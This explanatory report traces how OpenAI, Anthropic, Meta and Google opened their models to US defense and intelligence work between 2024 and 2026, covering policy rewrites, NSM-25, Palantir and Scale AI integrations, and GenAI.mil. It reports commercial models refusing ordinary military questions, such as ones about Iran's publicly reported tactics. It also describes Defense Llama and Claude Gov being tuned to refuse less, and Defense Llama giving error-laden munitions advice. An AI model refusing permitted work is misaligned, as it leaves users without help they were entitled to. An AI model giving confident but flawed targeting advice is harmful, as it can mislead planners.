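# How US frontier AI companies turned to defense and national security work in late 2024

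## The companies, the agencies and the order of events

In late 2024 the leading American AI companies began openly supplying the US military and intelligence agencies. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each allowed defense or intelligence uses of their models that their published rules had barred or restricted at the start of the year. Google dropped its pledge against building AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and by July 2025 four companies held contracts with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) worth up to $200 million each. The products are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, summarize documents and write code.

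Much of this became public between 4 and 7 November 2024. On Monday 4 November, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was offering its Llama models to US agencies working on national security and to their contractors. He listed fourteen partners, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the consultancy Deloitte. Another partner, Scale AI, released a military version of Llama the same day, for tasks including planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses, according to its *Defense Llama* (2024). OpenAI also announced its first Pentagon partnership for ChatGPT Enterprise, the business edition of its chatbot, that day. The trade news site FedScoop reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory would use it to cut paperwork and help with basic coding. On Thursday, two days after the presidential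 election, Anthropic and Palantir announced that intelligence and defense agencies would get Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud.

The shift was surprising because these companies had until very recently treated defense work as close to taboo, as Hays (2024) recalled later that month in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*. Meta and OpenAI had both prohibited military use of their models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once said there were things he would never do with the Pentagon. Anthropic had set out to make Claude "harmless." OpenAI's move was the least sudden of the three. It had dropped its written ban in January, and Lazzaro (2024) had described its sales effort in mid-October in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

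Investors and unnamed insiders told Hays that companies turned to defense work in late 2024 because models were very expensive to build and run, the Pentagon had money, and such work had become respectable in Silicon Valley. Clegg gave a public-spirited reason, that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did. Meta also had a more immediate embarrassment to address. As DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) recounts, reports had just surfaced that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with possible military uses. These explanations are compatible, and the sums at stake in 2024 were still modest. Hays found that most military work with generative AI consisted of small projects and tests.

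### Project Maven and the 2018 protest

The taboo against defense work grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video that human analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the technology. When Google's staff learned of the work, several thousand signed a letter in spring 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and some resigned.

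Google's management replied that the technology served only "non offensive purposes," but better analysis of drone footage can help someone choose what to strike. Hays reports that Pichai cancelled a vacation to reassure employees. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the Maven contract lapse the following year, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." The principles left considerable room for other military work, and Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

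The episode showed that engineers could force a large company out of a defense contract, and for some years other firms that wanted to hire those engineers avoided such contracts. By 2024 the engineers had less leverage. Hays points to the layoffs after the pandemic, which made employees warier of protest and gave management more freedom.

### Who supplies what, and on what terms

Five frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, were involved: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (maker of Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (maker of Grok). Each publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. A company that wants to serve the military can change that policy for everyone, or keep it and grant a contractual exception, a clause that lets a particular customer do what the policy otherwise forbids.

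An AI company can enforce its usage policy more easily when it runs the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep their model files private and let customers send requests to the models, so they can in principle refuse a customer or cut one off. Meta releases Llama with open weights, which means anyone can download the numerical values the model learned in training and run it on their own machines. Meta's rules still formally apply, but it cannot cut off access, so a Chinese military researcher and an American one could both use Llama. Meta calls this "open source," though Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama does not meet the definitions of the Open Source Initiative or the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation's definition, for instance, requires information about the training data and the freedom for anyone to reuse and improve the model.

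Few of these companies knew how to sell to the Pentagon, so they relied on integrators, contractors that build another company's model into a system the government already uses. The most important is Palantir, which makes software for analyzing large collections of data and has long sold mainly to government and defense customers. Scale AI began by labeling training data for other companies, and runs a platform called Donovan for military users. Anduril, a younger defense company, makes drones, sensors and the software that controls them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out the computers that run much of this software. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which runs a competing government cloud, is a major investor in OpenAI.

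Security accreditation gives the integrators much of their value. The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the information it may hold. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified information of increasing sensitivity, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret material needs separate systems. A newcomer needs years to win accreditation, but Palantir already had an IL6 system on AWS where it could deploy Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* concluded that companies already experienced in government contracting had a head start.

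The main government buyer in 2025 was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and buys AI across the department. The first project of OpenAI's government business was a pilot with the CDAO. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

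### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, eleven days before Meta's announcement, President Joe Biden signed the first US national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) defines a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Biden wanted agencies to use such models much more and to find out how dangerous they were.

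To speed up adoption, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days of the memorandum, the group had to propose changes to federal purchasing rules that would make purchases faster and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies also had to speed up security approval for AI on national security systems (broadly, the government's classified, military and intelligence systems) and look for ways to share models with each other.

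The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had first responsibility for testing models for danger. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, checking whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy had to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. The institute could test a model only with the company's consent, and the agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, judged whether it suited a military purpose.

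The limits on use came in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which the White House published the same day. Under it, agencies could not use AI on national security systems to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
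- unlawfully disadvantage people over traits such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, unless for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political identity and similar traits from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
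- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output, without a warning to the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The list is weaker than it looks. Two of the items forbid only what was already unlawful, and the items on emotions, casualty estimates and AI-written reports set conditions on practices that agencies could still continue. Experts convened by the Atlantic Council for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* also found some of the prohibitions narrowly drafted. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) explains that the list omits autonomous weapons because the White House left them to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which restricts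 such weapons without banning them. The list also omits choosing military targets.

Target selection would probably have counted as a "high-impact" use, a broad category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that put safety, rights or national security at significant risk. Agencies could use such AI if they first weighed the benefits against the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators and kept a human accountable. They had until April 2025, 180 days later and three months into the next presidency, to start applying these safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive individual safeguards for up to a year at a time, for instance where one would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

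All of these duties fell on agencies. The companies remained free to set stricter limits in their own policies, or none.

The November announcements were partly a response to the memorandum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that OpenAI had explored work with federal agencies in anticipation of it. But the companies had already begun turning to defense and national security work before the memorandum. Scale AI had spent about a year adapting Llama, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their terms months earlier. The memorandum made this work easier to defend politically and promised easier purchasing.

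The memorandum and the framework both outlasted the administration that wrote them. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to review the policies that had resulted from it. Yet WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) found that the memorandum had still not been rescinded that April. It formally remained unrescinded through the Pentagon contracts of summer 2025, although it is hard to tell from outside how far agencies followed the framework in that period.

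On 5 June 2026, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance," apparently including the framework. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and update Directive 3000.09. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, described the change as a loss of protection. Nguyen and Horowitz were less alarmed in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the Biden-era policies, saw more continuity than change, especially in the insistence that human commanders answer for what AI does, though he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out.

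On the text alone, EPIC has the stronger argument. Trump's memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but it contains nothing like the nine prohibitions, including the rule on nuclear decisions. Whether their loss matters in practice depends on the replacement policies, which were due in early September 2026.

### Chronology, January 2024 to July 2025

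The dollar figures below are contract ceilings, the most the Pentagon may spend, and the money actually committed can be far less.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI removes the explicit ban on military use from its usage policy |
| June 2024 | Anthropic announces contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25; the White House publishes the companion framework |
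| 4 November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors |
| 4 November 2024 | Scale AI releases Defense Llama |
| 4 November 2024 | OpenAI announces a ChatGPT Enterprise partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and AWS offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies |
| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril announce a partnership on defense against drones |
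| 6 December 2024 | Palantir and Anduril announce a consortium to bring AI to defense customers |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which orders a review of Biden-era AI policies |
| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI launches OpenAI for Government, with a CDAO contract worth up to $200 million |
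| 14 July 2025 | The CDAO announces contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million |

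## How each company changed its rules on military use

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened their rules on military use in a different way. OpenAI deleted a ban, while Anthropic kept its bans and negotiated exceptions with selected agencies. Meta kept its written ban but announced that the US government could use Llama. Google removed a list of things it had promised not to build.

### OpenAI deletes a phrase

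Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare." OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept made it public in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's edit only as making the policies clearer and adding "more service-specific guidance."

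OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that nobody, including the military, could use the company's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI had made the edit because it wanted to pursue some national security work that the old wording would have made awkward, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

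On 24 October 2024, the day of Biden's national security memorandum, OpenAI (2024) published a fuller statement. It repeated the bans on harming people, destroying property and developing weapons, and described a review process in which two internal teams judged each proposed national security project against the company's policies and a set of values. The possible projects it named were mild: scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. The review became part of the rules a year later, when OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval."

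The largest change in wording came on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced new principles. The company drew them up with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert, and after listening sessions with staff. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) without "appropriate human judgment and accountability," and attempts to evade the law or official oversight. The principles rule out little else in advance. They "do not categorically exclude" offensive military operations, because OpenAI thinks the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose. Work on targeting is also "not categorically disallowed," though a system that automates much of the targeting process must pass "heightened scrutiny."

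OpenAI says that "appropriate" human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area and the length of time. Under that wording, a weapon could select and attack a particular target by itself, within limits that a person had set. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its 2026 Pentagon agreement, which it announced as prohibiting the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems." Taken literally, that prohibition is stricter than the principles, and the two are consistent only if "direct" has a narrow meaning.

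The usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 still forbids ordinary customers to develop, buy or use weapons with OpenAI's help. But it allows "case-by-case exceptions" for specific partners, on written terms if necessary. OpenAI's system is therefore now close to the one Anthropic adopted in June 2024.

### Anthropic writes exceptions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited particular activities but did not ban military customers, so the company had no such ban to remove. An army could, for example, use Claude for help with its training manuals. But no one could use Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons," and businesses could not use it to track or target people covertly, a ban that extended to "battlefield management applications."

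The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) that took effect on 6 June 2024 added a paragraph about governments. It allows contracts with certain government customers to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

Anthropic said its first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Such work probably needed an exception because the general policy forbade tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which intelligence agencies routinely do. The bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied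 to government customers. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on the company's own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, has a much longer weapons section. The section now names software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the fitting of weapons to drones, and it still prohibits battlefield management. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the latest edits as clarifications of existing rules. The wording of the paragraph on government contracts has not changed since June 2024.

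That paragraph never limited the exceptions to intelligence analysis, and Anthropic has since gone beyond such work. AI Spectrum India, citing the company, reported that defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. By then Anthropic was refusing only two uses in its Pentagon contracts, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, far fewer than its public policy alone would suggest.

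### Meta exempts governments from a ban that stays in print

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2023, prohibited using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage," and for anything covered by US arms export rules. Meta kept this prohibition for Llama 3, and it was in force on 4 November 2024, when Clegg announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

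Clegg wrote of "responsible and ethical uses" and left it to governments to deploy AI in line with international law, but he did not mention the ban. Deccan Herald described the move as an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy, and a commentary in Startup Daily argued that it appeared to contravene that policy. A company can waive the terms of its own license, so the contradiction was probably not a legal problem, but Meta's announcement did not define where the exemption ended. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access.

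Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, issued in 2025, still contains the ban. Under the current procedure, described in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies and their partners can email a detailed request if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and Meta decides case by case. Meta also confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model, so it has to trust an agency to keep its promises. These terms cover Llama but not Muse, Meta's newer family of models.

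### Google replaces a list with a weighing

The AI principles that Google published in 2018, after the Project Maven protest, named four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
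- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Google promised in the same document to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It kept the list in its progress report for 2023, noting that the list "may evolve." Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found the list online as late as 30 January 2025, but it was gone by 4 February.

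Google's 2018 *AI Principles* excluded weapons and abusive surveillance whatever their benefits. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025 but kept almost the same general test, committing to projects "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks." It also softened its commitment on international law and human rights, and now promises "appropriate human oversight" and other checks to keep its work in line with them.

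Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that explained the revision, did not mention that Google had removed a list. It added one practical consideration, whether a project needs custom research or can use general-purpose technology that is already widely available. The rules have been stable since. Google (2026) reported that the revised principles still guided its work, and a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows the central clause still in place on 24 September 2026 (*Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*).

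### Three military tasks under each company's text

The table shows how each company's published rules apply to a US military customer. "Unsettled" means the wording gives no clear answer. A company may permit different uses in a private contract.

| Task | Company | 2023 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating foreign documents | OpenAI | Barred | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
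| | Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| | Meta | Barred | Allowed by exemption | Allowed by exemption |
| | Google | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Planning an operation | OpenAI | Barred | Unsettled | Possible with approval |
| | Anthropic | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but a contract can allow it |
| | Meta | Barred | Allowed by exemption | Allowed by exemption |
| | Google | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
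| Helping to choose a target | OpenAI | Barred | Unsettled | Possible with approval, after heightened scrutiny |
| | Anthropic | Barred | Barred | Barred, unless a contract allows it |
| | Meta | Barred | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| | Google | Barred | Barred | Unsettled |

Some of these judgments are open to argument because in 2023 both OpenAI and Meta listed military use under a heading about physical harm. A lawyer could have argued that the rules allowed translation because it was harmless. The plain wording suggests that they banned it, and The Intercept interpreted OpenAI's ban as covering any official Pentagon use.

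OpenAI's position on targeting at the end of 2024 is the least clear. Its policy forbade harming others but did not address analysis that a human officer uses to pick a target. In December the company began working with Anduril on defense against drones, so it evidently thought the rule allowed work on some systems that shoot at targets.

Meta clearly allows operational planning, since Clegg gave "planning operations" as an example of approved work. He also mentioned "identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities," which is close to choosing targets but not quite the same. Whether Anthropic allows operational planning is unclear, because battlefield management appears in its policy only as an example of tracking people, and a plan for moving supplies or troops need not track anyone.

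Of the four current texts, only Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly prohibits software for targeting, but the paragraph on contracts can override that prohibition for a government customer.

### Why the rules changed when they did

The companies mostly cited democracy and China to explain the changes. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development," and Google used nearly the same sentence the following February. Clegg made a similar case for American open models. The concern may well be sincere, but the rivalry with China was years old by 2024, so it does not explain why the companies changed their rules when they did. When OpenAI changed its rule in January 2024, its spokesperson, Felix, talked to The Intercept about clarity and DARPA and did not raise this concern.

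A more specific version of the China explanation is based on ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions that Chinese military-linked researchers had built on Llama. Reuters revealed the tool three days before Meta's announcement. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, gives reasons not to overstate its importance. The researchers had used a small, year-old version of Llama. Reuters reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, but it was unclear what "capable" meant, or whether anyone was using the tool. Meta called the role of one outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology.

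Meyer doubts that the report prompted Meta's announcement, because no company assembles that many partners in a few days. Scale AI's year of work on a military Llama supports him. He suggests a less direct link through the threat of export controls. After the Reuters story, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for controls to keep American AI out of China. Such controls could end Meta's practice of giving its models away, and Meta had reason to fear this reaction before the story appeared. Meta would have a better case against restrictions if American agencies and arms makers relied on Llama.

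OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they have an obvious reason to want a large new customer. Meta gives Llama away, so direct income from the Pentagon can explain very little of its decision. Protection from export controls, which could benefit Meta a great deal, helps fill that gap.

The election explains less than the November headlines suggested. OpenAI changed its rule ten months before the vote, Anthropic changed its rule five months before, and Meta announced its change the day before. Anthropic's deal with Palantir came two days after Trump's victory, but it relied on contract terms from June. Only Google's rule change fits a political explanation. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. No direct evidence connects the two, and Google had another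 motive because its main competitors were already in the market.

Government demand fits the sequence of events best. The Pentagon was interested well before the first rule change. In November 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the department's plans, although she thought most products were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. The Intercept also found that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had speculated openly about giving ChatGPT to its analysts. OpenAI then changed its policy with a DARPA project in mind, and Anthropic based its exceptions on the legal powers of particular agencies. Demand and revenue are hard to separate as explanations, because agencies that want the product will also pay for it.

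### The critics and the companies' replies

The first complaint was that the wording was vague. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a clear prohibition to an emphasis on "flexibility and compliance with the law." Much of warfare is lawful, so a promise to obey the law rules out little of it. Khlaaf expected the models' biases and factual errors to lead to more civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found it notable that OpenAI had dropped the words while militaries were using AI to target civilians in Gaza.

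Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, foresaw that banning "weapons" instead of "military and warfare" could let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, including command and control, while claiming that it had nothing to do with the weapon itself. Felix answered that a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp and applies in many settings. That is a fair defense of a rule for the general public, but it doesn't work well for armies, which exist partly to harm others. OpenAI has since confirmed in its 2026 principles that it can take on some targeting work.

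Another problem is that outsiders cannot check private exceptions. OpenAI compares its review process to the common law, in which decisions on individual cases build up "case law." But unlike courts, which publish their decisions, OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company." Anthropic's exceptions depend on its own judgment, and Meta's on an exchange of emails.

The companies' reply is reasonable up to a point. Some of the work is classified, and OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors." OpenAI also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a company can keep individual projects secret and still publish the categories of use it has approved, as Anthropic did in June 2024.

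Google met the broadest opposition, perhaps because its old promise had been the most explicit. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) objected that the company had broken its commitment to limit military use of its products. Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained in a letter to Pichai (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) that Google's post did not mention the deleted commitments and that its vague language had alarmed current and former employees. They asked whether Google was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult its workers before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

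*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson answered Bloomberg's request for comment with the same post. In it, Google argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should help support national security. This explains why Google wanted to work with the military, but not why it had to drop its ban on weapons and abusive surveillance, since the 2018 principles already allowed a great deal of other military work.

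## How the models reached soldiers and analysts

The rule changes of 2024 allowed military use of the models, but someone still had to install them on networks that military users could access. Where a model ran largely determined how much its developer could see of its use and whether the developer could step in. Meta gave its model files away, Anthropic supplied Claude through Palantir, and OpenAI partnered with a weapons maker and also sold ChatGPT directly to the government.

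### Llama becomes Defense Llama

A contractor can download Llama and build what it likes around the model without further involvement from Meta. Lockheed Martin (2024), for instance, added Llama to its AI Factory to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. One of the first uses was LMText Navigator, which processes large quantities of data on Lockheed's own premises, where Meta can't monitor the work or shut it off.

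Scale AI went further and changed the model itself. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that ordinary language models often declined to answer questions about warfare, even from approved officials on classified networks. Their developers had trained them for the general public, for whom such caution makes sense. Tadross said an officer who gets the answer "seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will slam the laptop shut.

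Scale's engineers therefore trained Llama 3 further on chosen examples of questions and good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and policies that reflect the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. To get the tone right, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the answers they prefer and training makes similar answers more likely. The intelligence agencies already had style guides, so Scale wrote many of its examples to match them.

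Scale AI offers Defense Llama only inside Donovan and only on systems the government controls. Scale decides what goes into each version, but the agency controls who may log in and can cut off access. On a classified network, Scale's staff presumably see only what the agency lets them see. Tadross said that some users in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, already had the model in November 2024, but he would not name the networks or the units.

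For DefenseScoop, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and a commercial model. One was which munition a planner should choose against a hardened structure with a civilian building nearby. Defense Llama gave a long answer listing several considerations, including the distance to the civilian building. The commercial model returned an apology and a statement that the question was outside its scope. When Tadross asked about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, the commercial model refused again, while Defense Llama gave several paragraphs that Tadross thought accurate.

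The refusal to answer the question about Iran supports Scale's case, since any newspaper could print an answer. But the demonstration showed only that Defense Llama would answer, and DefenseScoop did not assess whether its advice on munitions was good.

Later that month, The Intercept (2024) showed military and weapons experts a similar answer from Scale's website. In the example, a hypothetical user asked for a weapon that would destroy a concrete building with little collateral damage, and Defense Llama suggested several. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the answer "completely fails" and that a real targeting team would laugh at anyone who proposed using a chatbot this way. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, called it "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user." Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician,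 found factual errors about the weapons.

The experts disliked the question as much as the answer. A building's material is not enough information to choose a weapon, and a trained planner would have said so. Jenzen-Jones thought the answer would be most dangerous for someone without expertise in munitions, who would be less likely to notice the errors. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, said that relying on such a tool seemed to bypass the legal duties of military planners. These objections expose a weakness in Scale's effort to reduce refusals, because a good adviser sometimes refuses to answer, or at least asks for more facts.

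Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the picture merely showed that a customized model could respond to military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed product. Scale then added the caption "for demo purposes only." Horniak was right that an advertisement is poor evidence of how the real model performs, but Scale had chosen this example to promote a product it described as accurate. Scale did not answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers used Defense Llama this way, and Meta declined to comment.

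Independent testing would have helped to settle the matter, but Scale was involved in testing models as well as supplying them. In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, had picked the company to develop ways of testing language models for military planning.

### Claude inside Palantir's platform

Claude needed a host with security accreditation to run on classified networks. Under the arrangement Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, the Claude 3 and 3.5 models run inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects a language model to an organization's data and tools. Amazon supplies the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running AI models. Palantir hosts the system in its IL6 environment, so an analyst can use Claude on Secret material without sending anything to Anthropic's servers.

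The announced tasks would suit any large bureaucracy. Claude was to process large amounts of complex data, find patterns, help review and prepare documents, and inform officials' decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities." The companies' evidence that this would work came from an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents, built on AIP and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

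The following June, Anthropic announced models made specially for this market. In Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the company said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, and that only people working in classified environments could get access. The suggested uses now included strategic planning and operational support. Compared with the public models, Claude Gov:

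- refuses less often when it handles classified information;
- has a better grasp of intelligence and defense documents;
- is more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security;
- interprets complex cybersecurity data better.

The first difference matters most for control. A public model may refuse to work on a document marked secret, which is sensible if the document has leaked but unhelpful to an analyst whose job is to read it. Like Scale, Anthropic dealt with this problem by changing the model. It said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models but gave no figures for how much less the new models refused.

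According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company told a federal appeals court in an April 2026 filing that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude once it was deployed and had no "kill switch." It also said the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them. WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) adds that the company denied being able to manipulate Claude on classified military networks.

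Anthropic had an obvious motive for saying this, because the designation exists to protect national security systems from sabotage. But the claim is plausible, since classified networks are cut off from the public internet and an outside supplier cannot simply log in.

If Anthropic is right, a copy of Claude on a classified network is more like a downloaded copy of Llama than the two companies' business models suggest. Anthropic can keep the model files from the public and decline to supply the next version. But for the copy already installed, it has to rely on the contract, the refusals it trained into the model, and what Palantir and the government choose to tell it.

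### OpenAI and Anduril

On 4 December 2024, Anduril (2024) announced that it would combine OpenAI's models with its own defense systems and its Lattice software to protect American and allied personnel from drones "and other aerial devices." Stone and Jain reported for Reuters that the models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help the military detect, assess and respond to them in real time. The stated use was therefore limited to defense against attack from the air, but some OpenAI employees doubted the same day that this limit would hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post, reports that employees asked for more transparency and wanted to know how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against aircraft with people aboard. Their question was reasonable,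 because a model that helps to identify a drone could probably help to identify other aircraft too. OpenAI's ability to enforce the limit depends on where the models run. If they run inside Anduril's systems, Anduril and the military control the working copy, and OpenAI has to trust them to respect the limit.

### Direct supply and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon also began offering the companies' chatbots to its whole workforce. In December 2025 it unveiled GenAI.mil, a single portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Officials had planned to include Claude, but the contract dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

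The portal is for unclassified work, up to Impact Level 5. The Pentagon expects staff to use the OpenAI version, ChatGPT Mil, for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administrative work, such as filling out travel forms. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted ChatGPT for much the same kind of work in November 2024, and the portal now offers it to the entire department. The Pentagon decides which models appear on the portal, so it can add or drop a supplier without rebuilding a weapons or intelligence system.

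Developers have since made agreements to supply classified networks too. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. OpenAI says its agreement lets it keep "full discretion over our safety stack," the technical safeguards around a model. It says other labs reduced or removed such safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has kept a form of technical control that Anthropic says it lacked, but the main evidence so far is OpenAI's own description.

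### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

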